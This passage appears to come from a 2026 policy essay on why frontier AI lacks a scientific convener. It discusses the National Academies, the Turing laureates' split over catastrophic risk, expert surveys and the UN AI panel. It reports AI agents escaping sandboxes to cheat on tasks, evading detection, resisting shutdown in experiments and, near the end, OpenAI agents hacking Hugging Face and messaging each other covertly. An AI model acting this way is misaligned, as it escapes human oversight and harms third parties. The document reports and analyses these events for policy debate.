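A model that can handle tasks 23 times as complex is not necessarily 23 times as dangerous, and the trend may not continue. Committees can also update a draft while they work on it. Some findings, such as a list of the data that labour economists lack, will go out of date more slowly than a judgment about what AI can't yet do.

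In March 2025 the life sciences committee concluded that no available AI tool could design a new virus from scratch. That September, scientists at Stanford and the Arc Institute reported that they had used AI to design complete virus genomes, some of which worked in the laboratory. One of them, Brian Hie, had written the committee's background paper on AI models. The viruses infect only bacteria, and the team had used a known virus as a template, so the committee may still have been right about human diseases. But the academies do not revise published reports, so they would have to begin a new study to say what had changed.

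The academies can work much faster when they want to. In 2025, after the Environmental Protection Agency proposed withdrawing its finding that greenhouse gases endanger the public, the academies used private donations to review the evidence and published a full consensus report within about six weeks. But climate scientists had decades of agreed findings to draw on, and a committee on frontier AI would have few.

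The rapid format saves time by giving up most of what makes an academy report persuasive. The consultation on cybersecurity had three authors and five reviewers, whereas the study on work had a committee of ten and nine reviewers. The National Academies state that they only administered the consultation's review and editing, and that responsibility for the content "rests entirely with the individual authors". A minister or company executive who reads the consultation learns what three well-qualified people think, which those people could have published without an academy. An academy is useful as a scientific convener because it can speak for more people than the authors, and the rapid format prevents it from doing so.

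### Lost contracts and a threat to funding

The academies have had less money for this work since 2025. *National Academies, staggering from Trump cuts, on brink of dramatic downsizing* (Wadman, 2025) reported that they had already run budget deficits of $63 million in 2022 and $40 million in 2023. The Trump administration then cancelled contracts. *Report Shows National Academies Spending Drop as Trump Threatens Funding* (Zhang, 2026) reported that the National Research Council, which carries out the academies' studies, lost more than 50 federal contracts and cut its staff from 1,200 to 1,000. The council also merged five divisions into two centres with fewer boards and committees.

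The Council's spending fell from $205 million in 2024 to $189 million in 2025, and spending on its own work, such as committee meetings and staff pay, fell by 14 per cent. Its spending of money from the National Science Foundation, which had funded the report on AI and work, fell by 27 per cent. A spokesperson for the academies said that spending in one year may reflect grants from earlier years, so these figures do not measure the cancellations directly. The Academy of Sciences still ended 2025 with a small surplus, after raising its members' dues and freezing hiring.

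In 2026 the threat grew from single contracts to all federal funding, which had supplied nearly half of the academies' revenue in 2024. The dispute was over the climate science chapter of a reference manual on scientific evidence, which the academies produce with the Federal Judicial Center, the agency that trains judges. In January, 27 Republican state attorneys general objected to the chapter. The Center removed it from its website, but McNutt kept it on the academies' own. In May, 11 Republican members of Congress suggested barring the academies from federal money, and the White House budget director, Russell Vought, responded "On it" (Zhang, 2026, *Republican Lawmakers Suggest Cutting Off Funding for National Academies*).

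On 16 July the academies released a report on how far scientists can attribute individual heatwaves and storms to climate change. Three days later President Trump ordered officials to consider suspending or debarring the academies. Legal Planet's *Escalating the War on Science* (2026) explains that debarment generally bars a contractor from federal funding for up to three years, after notice and a chance to respond. It adds that the government can suspend the contractor in the meantime for up to 18 months, which is as long as a typical study takes.

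The critics' main complaint is about conflicts of interest. *Trump Proposes Defunding National Academies* (Zhang, 2026) summarises a letter in which 11 House Republicans pointed out that members of the committee on extreme weather had been involved in climate lawsuits or in teaching judges about climate, and that some of the committee's private funders were known for progressive views on the environment. They also objected that nobody who disagreed with mainstream climate science had reviewed the manual's chapter. It is fair to ask who wrote and paid for the manual, because judges rely heavily on it and lawyers and courts expect it to be impartial. The academies had removed one scientist from the weather committee in January 2025, on the day an oil industry blog criticised her for saying that research on extreme weather had a role in litigation.

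Debarment would reach far beyond those complaints, since it would also stop federally funded work on medicine, transport and AI. The people who wrote the manual called its peer review "extensive and rigorous", and Legal Planet argues that the president's post shows a dispute over ideology rather than misconduct. His intervention may make debarment harder to defend. In Federal News Network's *A dispute involving the National Academies continues to test the suspension* (2026), the lawyer David Robbins says that things get complicated when a president appears to have already reached a conclusion. The dispute was still open in late September.

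This may well explain some of the academies' recent caution, but it doesn't explain why they did not convene AI researchers after the 2023 open letter, when the contracts were still in place. Randy Schekman, a Nobel-winning biologist who chairs one of their studies, told Zhang that the leadership had "tried to keep a low profile" to avoid provoking the administration. Leaders in that position have little reason to enter a dispute over how fast American AI companies should move.

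A study of frontier AI would also be easy to attack on the same grounds as the climate panels, because many of the best-informed people work for the companies or own their shares. The academies accept some of these conflicts and disclose them. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft sat on the committee on work, whose report has an appendix on an unavoidable conflict of interest, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, was one of the report's reviewers. This is workable for a study that makes no recommendations, but if a committee recommended for or against slowing down, its opponents would probably attack its membership first.

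### Academies in other countries

Britain's Royal Society has also concentrated on what AI means for science. It published a report on machine learning in 2017 and another on AI in research in 2024. In June 2024 it held a two-day forum with the US National Academy of Sciences, at which speakers from universities, Google DeepMind and Microsoft discussed protein structures, weather forecasts and the responsible use of AI. The Academy's summary, *An inflection point for scientific research*, says the forum was not designed to produce conclusions or recommendations. By then the British government had its AI Security Institute, so ministers had less need to ask the Royal Society about frontier models.

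China's main academy, the Chinese Academy of Sciences, elects eminent scientists as members, but unlike the US Academy, it is part of the state and runs more than a hundred research institutes, some of which develop AI models. It could reach Chinese researchers and officials more directly than the US Academy reaches American ones, but it would also find it harder to contradict its government.

Despite these differences, the American, British and Chinese academies jointly convened the 2015 summit on human gene editing. They do not appear to have organised anything similar on frontier AI, and political relations have since worsened. In 2022 the US government restricted exports to the Chinese Academy's computing institute. The three governments treat frontier AI as a strategic asset, whereas biologists could discuss embryos without touching on military power.

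Academies also issue joint statements. In 2019, the science academies of the G7, a group of seven wealthy democracies, published one on AI and society ahead of that year's summit. Such statements reach heads of government, but no one has to act on them, and China is not in the G7.

The InterAcademy Partnership, a network of about 150 academies that includes China's, has a wider reach. It has helped write norms in biology. Dozens of its members endorsed a statement on biosecurity in 2005, and in 2021 it worked with Tianjin University and Johns Hopkins University on guidelines for codes of conduct meant to keep biologists from contributing to weapons. A similar text for AI developers is possible, but it would need some way to influence the companies, and most of the Partnership's members are in countries with no frontier developer.

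The US National Academy of Sciences has no particular reason to expect AI developers to listen to it, and this is a bigger obstacle than division among national academies. The 1974 pause on some recombinant DNA experiments needed only one country's academy, with no treaty or joint statement. The US Academy could make a similar appeal about AI, since most of the leading developers are in the United States.

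### The academies' own account

The academies do not accept that they have neglected AI. In a September 2026 article on their website, Kearney places them "at the forefront" of efforts to understand it. Shubin says in the article that they have played a leading role whenever a breakthrough technology emerged and are "continually seeking opportunities to explore how it can be pursued and applied safely".

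The range of their work supports part of this, since few institutions have examined AI in so many areas. But Shubin describes a body that guides decision-makers and does not make the decisions itself, and he does not mention the possibility of another appeal like the Berg letter. His predecessor, McNutt, was, if anything, more interested in getting scientists to use AI. In her last annual address, in June, she urged researchers to work with industry and rely more on AI to speed up discovery (Mogensen, 2026, *U.S. science must innovate or die, National Academy of Sciences president says*).

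The best support for Shubin's account may be an unfinished National Academies study, *Strengthening Preparedness Against Novel Biological Threat Agents Enabled Through Artificial Intelligence*. Its committee is to recommend how to manage the risks of AI models in biology, including "guidance for developers on preventing misuse". That would bring the academies closer to setting norms for AI developers. The sponsor is CEPI, an international coalition that funds vaccines against epidemic diseases. CEPI can write the committee's advice into its vaccine grants, as NIH once did with advice on gene splicing, but a frontier AI company that doesn't need CEPI's money could ignore the guidance.

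## The Turing Award winners' split over catastrophic risk

No academy has judged how dangerous frontier AI is overall, so journalists and governments ask famous individuals. They most often turn to Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on deep learning, the method of training many-layered neural networks that underlies today's AI models. Hinton and Bengio warn that AI could escape human control and might wipe out humanity, but LeCun is not worried about either possibility.

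Another explanation for AI's lack of a scientific convener is that the founders of modern AI disagree about whether it could destroy humanity. On this view, nobody can speak for the field, and companies and governments have little reason to defer to the field.

### Hinton, Bengio and LeCun since 2023

Hinton left Google in the spring of 2023, after ten years there, so that he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering the effect on the company. He had thought that machines cleverer than people were at least thirty years away, but no longer believed it. He is now an emeritus professor at the University of Toronto and shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics. Constantin (2026), in *‘We’re creating alien beings’*, reports that he puts the chance of AI wiping out humanity in the coming decades at 10 to 20 per cent. Kennedy (2026), in *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an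 AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*, counts him among those who want a rapid slowdown in development.

Hinton's main reason is that being intelligent does not give a system good intentions. In *'Sock puppets'*, Field (2026) quotes him telling a Toronto audience in November that "being intelligent and wanting what we want" are very different things. Companies train models partly on people's ratings of their answers. Hinton thinks this produces answers people like but doesn't ensure that the model pursues the goals its developers intended. He adds that there are few examples in nature of a less intelligent system controlling a more intelligent one.

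Bengio, a professor at the University of Montreal, signed the March 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. That year he wrote that human-level AI might be years or decades away, after previously thinking it was decades or centuries away. In 2025 he founded LawZero, a nonprofit trying to build advanced AI that is safe by design. According to RTL Today's *'We're losing control,' AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio tells AFP* (2026), Canada and Germany awarded it 300 million Canadian dollars in September 2026. He also chairs the panel behind the *International AI Safety Report*.

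Bengio relies more than Hinton on what AI models have already done. In *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*, he told governments in September that AI agents had escaped containment to cheat on their tasks and had tried to evade detection. He named three global threats: misuse by terrorists and others, the concentration of power, and loss of control. He conceded that the future "remains uncertain and debated", but thought the possible harm was too severe to wait for certainty.

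In 2023 LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, refused to sign the pause letter because he disagreed with its premise. That June he called fears of an AI takeover "preposterously ridiculous". He has since left Meta and started AMI Labs, which develops "world models", systems that learn to predict what happens in the physical world. Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, found him no more worried in October 2026. LeCun blamed the year's incidents on poor human oversight and bad system design, and called Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, "deluded".

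LeCun has argued for years that the wish to dominate others evolved in social animals and does not come with intelligence, so a machine would not have it unless someone built it in. He also expects engineers to make AI safe as they did jet engines, by gradually improving designs that nobody could have made safe before building them.

Two of the three have an obvious stake in the dispute, though their interests probably don't explain much of the disagreement. LeCun's company will do better if investors lose faith in language models, the text-trained systems that OpenAI and Anthropic sell. But he held much the same views at Meta, which was spending heavily on those models. Bengio's LawZero attracts public money because governments are worried, but he signed the pause letter two years before it existed.

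### Sutton, Barto and Yao

Around eighty people have won the Turing Award, and most work on subjects far from AI. At least three other winners have taken positions on catastrophic risk that complicate the usual account of Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio against Yann LeCun.

Andrew Barto, an emeritus professor at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, and Richard Sutton, of the University of Alberta, won the 2024 award for their work on reinforcement learning. Barto had signed a statement about the risk of extinction from AI in 2023. Sutton expects AI to succeed humanity and thinks people should prepare for this rather than try to stop it. He defended this view in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, arguing that no single authority decides for humanity, that researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works, that they won't stop at the human level, and that the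 most intelligent agents will gain resources and power over time.

Hinton could accept most of that reasoning, but he would call the outcome a disaster. Sutton suggests that people could think of advanced AI as their offspring. The two men disagree mainly about what is worth preserving, which experiments on neural networks could not settle.

Andrew Yao won the award in 2000 for his work on the theory of computation. He is a dean at Tsinghua University in Beijing. *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, a website about a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, lists him as a signatory of the statements from Oxford, Beijing and Venice. In 2024 he, Hinton, Bengio and others wrote *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, an article in *Science*. They asked large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety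 and ethics. His support makes it harder to dismiss worry about catastrophic risk as a Western concern.

### Who signed the public statements

The best-known statement is a single sentence from May 2023: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside other risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, the organisers wanted to create common knowledge of how many experts took the most severe risks seriously. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* lists three Turing Award winners as signatories: Hinton, Bengio and the cryptographer Martin Hellman. Barto, who also signed, won the award later. LeCun did not sign, as DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* noted at the time.

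| Date | What the signatories asked for | Turing Award winners who signed include |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | A six-month pause in training the most powerful models | Bengio |
| May 2023 | Global priority for reducing the risk of extinction from AI | Hinton, Bengio, Hellman, Barto |
| October 2023 | Openness in AI, as a safeguard against concentrated control | LeCun |
| March 2024 | International red lines for AI development (Beijing) | Hinton, Bengio, Yao |
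| September 2024 | International cooperation and independent safety research (Venice) | Hinton, Bengio, Yao |
| September 2025 | A binding agreement on red lines by the end of 2026 | Hinton, Bengio, Yao |
| October 2025 | A ban on developing superintelligence until two conditions are met | Hinton, Bengio |
| October 2026 | Strong containment of AI models that can hack | Hinton, Bengio |

The meetings in Beijing and Venice produced more specific requests than the famous sentence. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024) describes the Beijing meeting, where scientists proposed limits that no AI developer should cross. After the Venice meeting, Fortune (2024) reported a proposal for global funds, financed by governments, philanthropists and companies, to pay for independent research on checking AI systems.

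Only company employees signed the July 2026 letter about pacing AI development (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Professors such as Hinton and Bengio were never candidates, so their absence is not a sign that they disagreed with it.

Hinton and Bengio were among those who signed the October 2025 statement on the day it appeared (SiliconANGLE, 2025). It called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at nearly every mental task. According to The Decoder's *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence*, the signatories wanted the ban to last until there was "strong public buy-in" and a "broad scientific consensus" that developers could proceed safely and controllably. A poll could measure public support, but the field has no recognised way to establish when a scientific consensus exists. The signatories therefore made the end of the ban depend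 on a kind of institution that AI lacks.

### Whether present methods lead to human-level AI

LeCun and Sutton both think language models will not lead to human-level intelligence. LeCun argues that text contains too little information about how the physical world works, and Sutton argues that the models imitate what people have written and do not learn from the consequences of their own actions. Hinton believes large neural networks really understand much of what they process, and according to Field, he now thinks superintelligence is closer than he ever believed.

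Recent results in mathematics favour Hinton. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78* reports that in July 2026 OpenAI published ten results from an internal model, each of which solved or substantially advanced a long-standing open problem. LeCun can reply that mathematics, like text, consists of symbols, and that robots still have to cope with physical settings such as kitchens. That is a reasonable point about robots, but an AI model doesn't need physical skills to break into a bank's computers.

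LeCun wants to build machines as capable as people using methods other than language models. If AMI Labs or a competitor succeeds, the failings of language models will no longer be a reason for calm. His doubts about present methods could justify expecting more time to prepare, but his "zero concerns" must depend on believing that people will be able to control whatever comes next.

### Whether people could control such systems

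LeCun's point about social animals answers only part of Hinton's worry, because a machine could seek power without an evolved desire for it. A system can pursue almost any goal better if it has more resources and isn't switched off, so it could try to secure both as a means to that goal. Researchers call this instrumental convergence.

LeCun has a better answer, which he calls objective-driven AI. Such a system would choose actions by checking them against objectives and guardrails that its designers built in, and it could not act outside them. In August 2025 Hinton suggested that developers try to give AI something like a mother's instinct to protect her child, since a baby is a rare example of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one. LeCun replied that this was a simplified version of what he had advocated for years, and suggested submission to humans and empathy as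 two of the guardrails.

Hinton and LeCun agree that a safe AI would need aims that keep it from harming people, but disagree about how hard it is to provide them. Today's developers can't write such aims directly into a model. They train it on examples and rewards, then test it to find out what it has learned. LeCun's guardrails belong to a different design that nobody has yet shown to work at the scale of frontier models. Both men may be right, LeCun about the systems he hopes to build and Hinton about the ones companies now sell.

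They disagree in the same way about the 2026 incidents. LeCun told Forlini that the OpenAI agents that broke into the software platform Hugging Face were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" and that their sandboxes, the sealed environments meant to hold them, were leaky. Bengio told the Security Council that agents had acted against instructions. An agent that hacks another company to get a better test score is pursuing the goal its developers set, but by means they did not want. Hinton fears very similar behavior from more capable systems.

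Sutton distrusts calls for central control over the goals of AI and prefers cooperation between many agents with different goals, as in a human society. His view does little to explain what happens when one of those agents is much stronger than the rest.

### Testing, containment and the right to decide

The laureates come closest to agreeing on how AI companies behave now. When Barto won his award in March 2025, he complained that releasing software to millions of people without safeguards was not good engineering practice. Bengio wants developers to show independent experts that a system is safe to train and, later, that it is safe to deploy. LeCun thinks many AI companies lack a basic understanding of cybersecurity. He is less alarmed about the consequences, but he was not defending how the companies test their models.

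In October 2026 a group of scientists tried to use this common ground in *An Open Letter on AI and Cybersecurity from the Scientific Community* (2026), which has 420 signatories, many of them specialists in computer security. They wrote that one could see the recent incidents as evidence of how much alignment matters, or as an "irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices", which is more or less LeCun's view. They concluded that the field needs better alignment and stronger sandboxes, so a reader can accept the recommendations without choosing between the two explanations.

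The signatories asked organisations that develop, deploy or test AI models capable of hacking to contain them securely at once, starting by disconnecting them from the internet. They also proposed an international body that would set standards for giving models more freedom, and would record and eventually publish every containment failure. Constantin reports that Hinton and Bengio both signed.

This comes closer to the Berg letter than anything else the laureates have signed. It is narrow and describes the work in question, and laboratories could act on it immediately. But the Berg letter had the Academy's endorsement, and NIH was ready to act on it. The 2026 signatories had only their own reputations to back their statement, and they had to propose a new body because they knew of none that could set the standards.

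The laureates differ more about who should make the rules. Bengio wants governments to license frontier AI, as they do medicines and aircraft, and to require liability insurance. He told the Security Council that "decisions that affect us all should be made by us all". LeCun has long argued that heavy regulation would leave a few companies in control of AI, and that publishing models openly is the better protection. Although they propose almost opposite remedies, both men fear concentrated power, which Bengio names as one of his three threats.

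A Turing Award gives neither of them special standing to decide how much risk of misuse people should accept in return for weaker monopolies. Molecular biologists faced the same objection in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in 1976.

### What a prize is worth as evidence about the future

Hinton, Bengio and LeCun won the Turing Award for making neural networks work after most of their colleagues had given up on the approach. Their success shows technical brilliance and excellent judgment on one large question, but not an ability to forecast AI's effects on society. Their records on smaller predictions are mixed.

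Hinton and LeCun have both made wrong predictions about AI, Hinton by expecting too much too soon and LeCun by expecting too little. In 2016 Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten, but hospitals still employ radiologists. In January 2022 LeCun doubted that even a "GPT-5000" could learn from text alone that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Language models were answering such questions correctly within about a year.

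The psychologist Philip Tetlock found a similar weakness in other experts. Over about twenty years he collected forecasts from 284 specialists in politics and economics. On average they barely beat chance and did worse than simple statistical rules, and the most famous tended to be less accurate than the rest. The same may not be true of AI experts, but fame is at best a poor reason to trust a forecast.

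Suppose someone begins with even odds on the claim that AI poses a serious catastrophic risk, and that each of the three laureates is independently right 60 per cent of the time. If the claim is true, the chance that Hinton and Bengio affirm it and LeCun denies it is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4, or 0.144. If it is false, the chance of the same pattern is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.6, or 0.096. The probability that the claim is true, given this split, is therefore:

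0.144 / (0.144 + 0.096) = 0.6

If each laureate is independently right 60 per cent of the time, a two-to-one split raises an undecided person's confidence in the majority view only from 50 to 60 per cent. LeCun's opinion cancels one of the others, so the split is as informative as one laureate's opinion. Even if all three had agreed, the figure would have been only 77 per cent.

Even this is too generous, because the three are not independent. LeCun did postdoctoral research under Hinton, and he and Bengio were colleagues at Bell Labs in the 1990s. If Hinton and Bengio have influenced each other so much that their views amount to one opinion, LeCun's opposing view cancels it and the listener is back at 50 per cent. Adding winners of other prizes helps even less, since the opinion of a Nobel laureate in chemistry, for example, is very weak evidence about AI. This limits the weight of a declaration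 supporting efforts to enable a coordinated slowdown of AI, which, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, more than 200 participants in a Global Nobel Laureates Assembly adopted in the summer of 2026.

Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, makes this complaint more harshly. Constantin quotes him as saying that all of Hinton's predictions have been wrong and that the figure of 10 to 20 per cent is "not grounded on science". A slowdown would hurt Nvidia's chip sales, but Huang is right that no accepted calculation produces the number. Hinton answered that he was pointing to a serious risk, not making a specific prediction, and that nobody would board a bus with a 10 per cent chance of crashing.

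The bus comparison assumes that the passenger already knows the odds, which is the point in dispute, but it does show that people can act without knowing the odds exactly. An official who averaged Hinton's lower figure of 10 per cent with a figure of zero for LeCun would still have to plan for a 5 per cent chance of human extinction, a risk few governments would tolerate from a power station.

Booth (2026), in *AI ‘godfather’ Geoffrey Hinton*, also reports Hinton's warning that AI could cause a major disruption by the end of 2027, for instance by briefly knocking out a power grid or the financial system. People will soon be able to check this forecast, but because it says only that AI "could" cause a disruption, it would not be proved wrong if nothing happened.

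### What surveys of the wider field found

Surveys include researchers who never appear on television. The best-known series began in 2016, when Katja Grace and colleagues questioned 352 researchers who had published at two leading AI conferences. The median respondent gave a 5 per cent chance that the long-run effect of human-level AI would be "extremely bad", for example human extinction. A second survey, of 738 researchers in 2022, had the same median.

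In October 2023 the team surveyed 2,778 authors from six leading venues and published the results as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They put the question about extinction in several ways, each to a different part of the sample:

| Cause of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" | Median answer | Mean answer |
|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 5% | 16.2% |
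| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 10% | 19.4% |

The third outcome can't be more likely than the first, because losing control of AI is only one way that advances in AI could cause a disaster. Yet the median estimate for the third was twice as high. Different people answered each question, but the samples were large enough that chance probably doesn't explain the gap. Many respondents evidently had no settled estimate and reacted to the wording. Only about 15 per cent of the researchers contacted took part, and those who worry about AI may have been more inclined to reply, though the invitation did not mention extinction.

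These answers are hard to reconcile with LeCun's figure of zero. Depending on the question, between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents gave at least a 10 per cent chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. But 68 per cent thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. The typical respondent was optimistic but did not rule out catastrophe, a position that neither side of the public dispute represents very well.

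On other questions the field has been closer to LeCun. In the AAAI panel's survey of 475 people, published in 2025, 76 per cent thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up existing methods would produce artificial general intelligence. Most also opposed halting research on such systems until someone could guarantee control over them. Both surveys predate the incidents and mathematical results of 2026, so opinion may have shifted considerably.

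Severin Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports a smaller survey of 111 AI experts, in which 78 per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Only 21 per cent had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea behind much of Hinton's worry. This may help explain the disagreement, since some researchers have apparently rejected the argument for catastrophic risk while others have never encountered it. A count of opinions does not distinguish between these groups.

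Professional forecasters are more sceptical. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit, ran a tournament in which specialists argued for months with "superforecasters", people with excellent records on short-term predictions. At the end, the AI specialists' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3 per cent, and the superforecasters' was 0.38 per cent. Both groups had a financial incentive to persuade and to listen, but their estimates barely converged.

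The institute later checked some of the nearer forecasts. The superforecasters had given AI a 2.3 per cent chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the specialists had given it an 8.6 per cent chance. AI models reached that standard in July 2025. This should reduce confidence in forecasters who expected slow progress, though one event can't show which group is right about 2100.

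In a follow-up project published in 2024, the institute had eleven people who were worried about AI and eleven sceptics work together for eight weeks. Their median estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 remained about 20 per cent for the worried and 0.1 per cent for the sceptics. But for a wider range of bad outcomes over a thousand years, the figures were about 40 and 30 per cent. Many of the sceptics apparently expected dangerous AI to arrive later, so much of the disagreement was about timing. This finding, which is useful to policy-makers, came from an organised process and had not emerged from televised interviews with the laureates.

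Combining many opinions by arithmetic would be no substitute for such a process, because someone also has to examine the reasons behind them. If 100 independent researchers were each right 60 per cent of the time and divided 60 to 40, the formula used above for three laureates would give the majority a more than 99.9 per cent chance of being right. That figure is not credible, because real researchers are not independent. They read the same papers, attended the same few universities and often share an employer.

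### Eminent dissent at Asilomar

The biologists of 1975 also had famous dissenters. Joshua Lederberg, who had won a Nobel Prize for work on bacterial genetics, knew the organisms as well as anyone at Asilomar. He worried that recommendations meant to be temporary would become law. James Watson had signed the Berg letter, but at the meeting he wanted to end the pause without the proposed restrictions. He argued that nobody could measure the risk. Maxine Singer, one of the organisers, challenged him to explain what had changed since he signed.

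Their objections resemble those of today's sceptics. Lederberg feared premature regulation, as LeCun does, and Watson refused to let a danger that nobody could quantify limit valuable work, much as Huang rejects Hinton's percentage. Both biologists were prominent, and Watson was probably the most famous molecular biologist alive.

The meeting still reached a decision. The organisers wrote a draft overnight, handed it out on the last morning and asked for a show of hands, and only a few people voted against it. Lederberg and Watson had the chance to speak but were outvoted. The NIH rules that followed applied to them too, because their laboratories also depended on federal grants.

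The decision did not have to be right for biologists to follow it. Watson later said publicly that he regretted supporting the pause, but biologists who agreed with him still obeyed the rules until NIH relaxed them.

Admittedly, the participants at Asilomar had an easier task. They had to choose precautions for a few kinds of experiment, and someone who thought the danger remote could accept a safety cabinet as a minor inconvenience. They did not have to estimate the probability of human extinction. The dissenters were also a small minority, whereas AI researchers divide more evenly on questions such as whether present methods will lead to human-level AI. A body that tried to settle every part of the laureates' dispute would probably fail.

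A scientific body for AI would not have to settle whether AI research and development poses an existential threat. Bengio and LeCun took opposite sides on that question in a public debate in Toronto in June 2023, and the audience voted on the result. No one has asked them to vote with a few hundred colleagues on how to contain a model that can hack, though what they have said about insecure sandboxes suggests they might well vote the same way.

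Hinton, Bengio, Barto and LeCun have all, in different ways, criticized how companies build, test or contain their models, yet no scientific body has turned that shared criticism into rules that the companies must follow. This is the best reason to doubt that the laureates' split causes the lack of authority. If disagreement were the main obstacle, scientists should already have authority on the points where the laureates agree.

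The split makes the problem worse because politicians can choose the scientist who suits them. RTL Today reports that President Trump dismissed warnings about AI as "hoaxes" in September 2026, and he could point to a Turing Award winner who agrees that the fear of extinction is baseless. When a respected body has heard the dissenters and recorded how many colleagues they persuaded, an official who quotes a dissenter has to explain why the unpersuaded colleagues are wrong. No such body has done this for AI's dissenters or its alarmists. Their split is mostly a result of that absence, and it would look much smaller if such a body existed.

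## The international panels that now assess AI

Since 2024, three international groups have brought researchers together to write down what the field knows about AI or what it most needs to study, so officials who want to know what AI scientists think do not have to choose between Hinton and LeCun. The most ambitious group is the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which has 40 members from 37 countries. It is probably the closest thing AI has to a scientific convener.

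### Forty members and a vote of 117 to 2

The UN General Assembly created the panel by consensus on 26 August 2025. According to the United Nations' *FAQ*, the panel must publish an annual report on the opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI, and may add shorter "thematic briefs" when it sees a need. It presents its findings at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a new UN forum open to every government. The panel cannot set rules, enforce standards or prescribe policy.

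The UN invited applications in the autumn of 2025 and received over 2,600 from more than 140 countries. Three UN bodies reviewed the candidates, and the Secretary-General, António Guterres, proposed 40 people, with no more than two from any country. The reviewers gave the most weight to expertise but also considered region, gender and nominations from governments. Most of the 40 are AI researchers. The others include a philosopher, a specialist in children's rights online, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. In March 2026 the members elected Ressa and Yoshua Bengio as co-chairs.

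The United States insisted on a recorded vote, and on 12 February 2026 the Assembly approved the list by 117 to 2. Only Paraguay joined the United States in voting against. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the remaining 72 members did not vote. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* records the American objection that the panel was a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". In the same speech, according to the Associated Press' *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026), Lauren Lovelace of the US mission said that her country would not "cede authority over AI to international bodies" that authoritarian governments might influence. She also complained that the UN had not chosen the members transparently.

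Her first objection is hard to reconcile with the panel's mandate, since the panel cannot even recommend a policy and so has no authority for anyone to cede to it. The complaint about transparency is fairer, because the UN's published criteria do not show why the reviewers preferred one qualified applicant to another. Ukraine complained specifically about the Russian member, Andrei Neznamov, a managing director at the state-owned bank Sberbank.

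America's allies in Europe and Asia voted for the panel, as did China and Russia. Few scientific bodies have such wide support. But most of the leading AI developers are American, and the US government, which has the most power over them, rejects the panel.

### The July 2026 report

The panel published its first findings on 1 July, less than five months after the vote. Ressa told reporters at the launch that the members had written the text "in about a month and a half", according to the United Nations transcript.

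The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) warns above all that AI is improving faster than anyone can measure or govern it. On Humanity's Last Exam, 2,500 questions that experts designed to be very hard for AI, the best score rose from 8 to 45 per cent in 16 months. Safety tests have become less trustworthy because some models can detect when they are being tested. The panel finds no scientific guarantee that AI agents, systems that plan and act with little supervision, will obey instructions. It cites laboratory experiments in which models broke safety rules to avoid being shut down.

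The panel also reported that the United States has 75 per cent of the computing power of the 500 largest known AI clusters, and China has 15 per cent. It said government experts mostly see the test data that developers choose to share, so confidence in a model's safety "largely depends on developer goodwill". METR's reviews of Anthropic support this, even though METR had unusually good access.

The report covers more of the subject than any single document from a US academy. Much of it concerns harms that get less attention in arguments about extinction. In Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, machine translation has turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". The panel also acknowledged conflicting evidence about jobs. Employment among young American workers in occupations exposed to AI has fallen by roughly 15 per cent relative to others, while Danish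 data show almost no effect.

Ressa called the report's contents "the minimum we all agree on". According to its disclaimer, the report represents a broad consensus, and no member has to endorse every point. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, object that the panel has smoothed over disagreement that it is supposed to document alongside consensus. These critics are not hostile to the idea of the panel, since one of them, Virginia Dignum, served on the UN advisory group that proposed it. They have a good point, because an official can learn from the report what all 40 members could accept, but not how many of them share LeCun's view of catastrophic risk or what would change their minds.

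At the launch, a journalist asked why the panel had not recommended an international body to examine new models before release. Bengio replied that recommendations would politicise the work and "pollute our ability" to provide evidence. The panel does not always follow this rule. It wrote, for example, that "legal incentives are needed for companies to develop safer systems", which is a recommendation, though too general for anyone to carry out.

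### How OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face

The panel's first brief was about a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, two weeks after the launch. OpenAI, a customer, contacted the company the next day to ask whether any OpenAI data was affected. On 20 July OpenAI found evidence that its own AI agents had carried out the attack, and it admitted this publicly a day later.

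*OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) summarises the investigators' findings. OpenAI had been testing how well its models could hack, using a set of problems called ExploitGym, without the safeguards it uses in public products. Some of the problems may have been impossible to solve. The agents were meant to work separately but began leaving one another messages through a file-sharing system. METR and Redwood Research, which studied the records, counted 1,200 agents and 70,000 messages.

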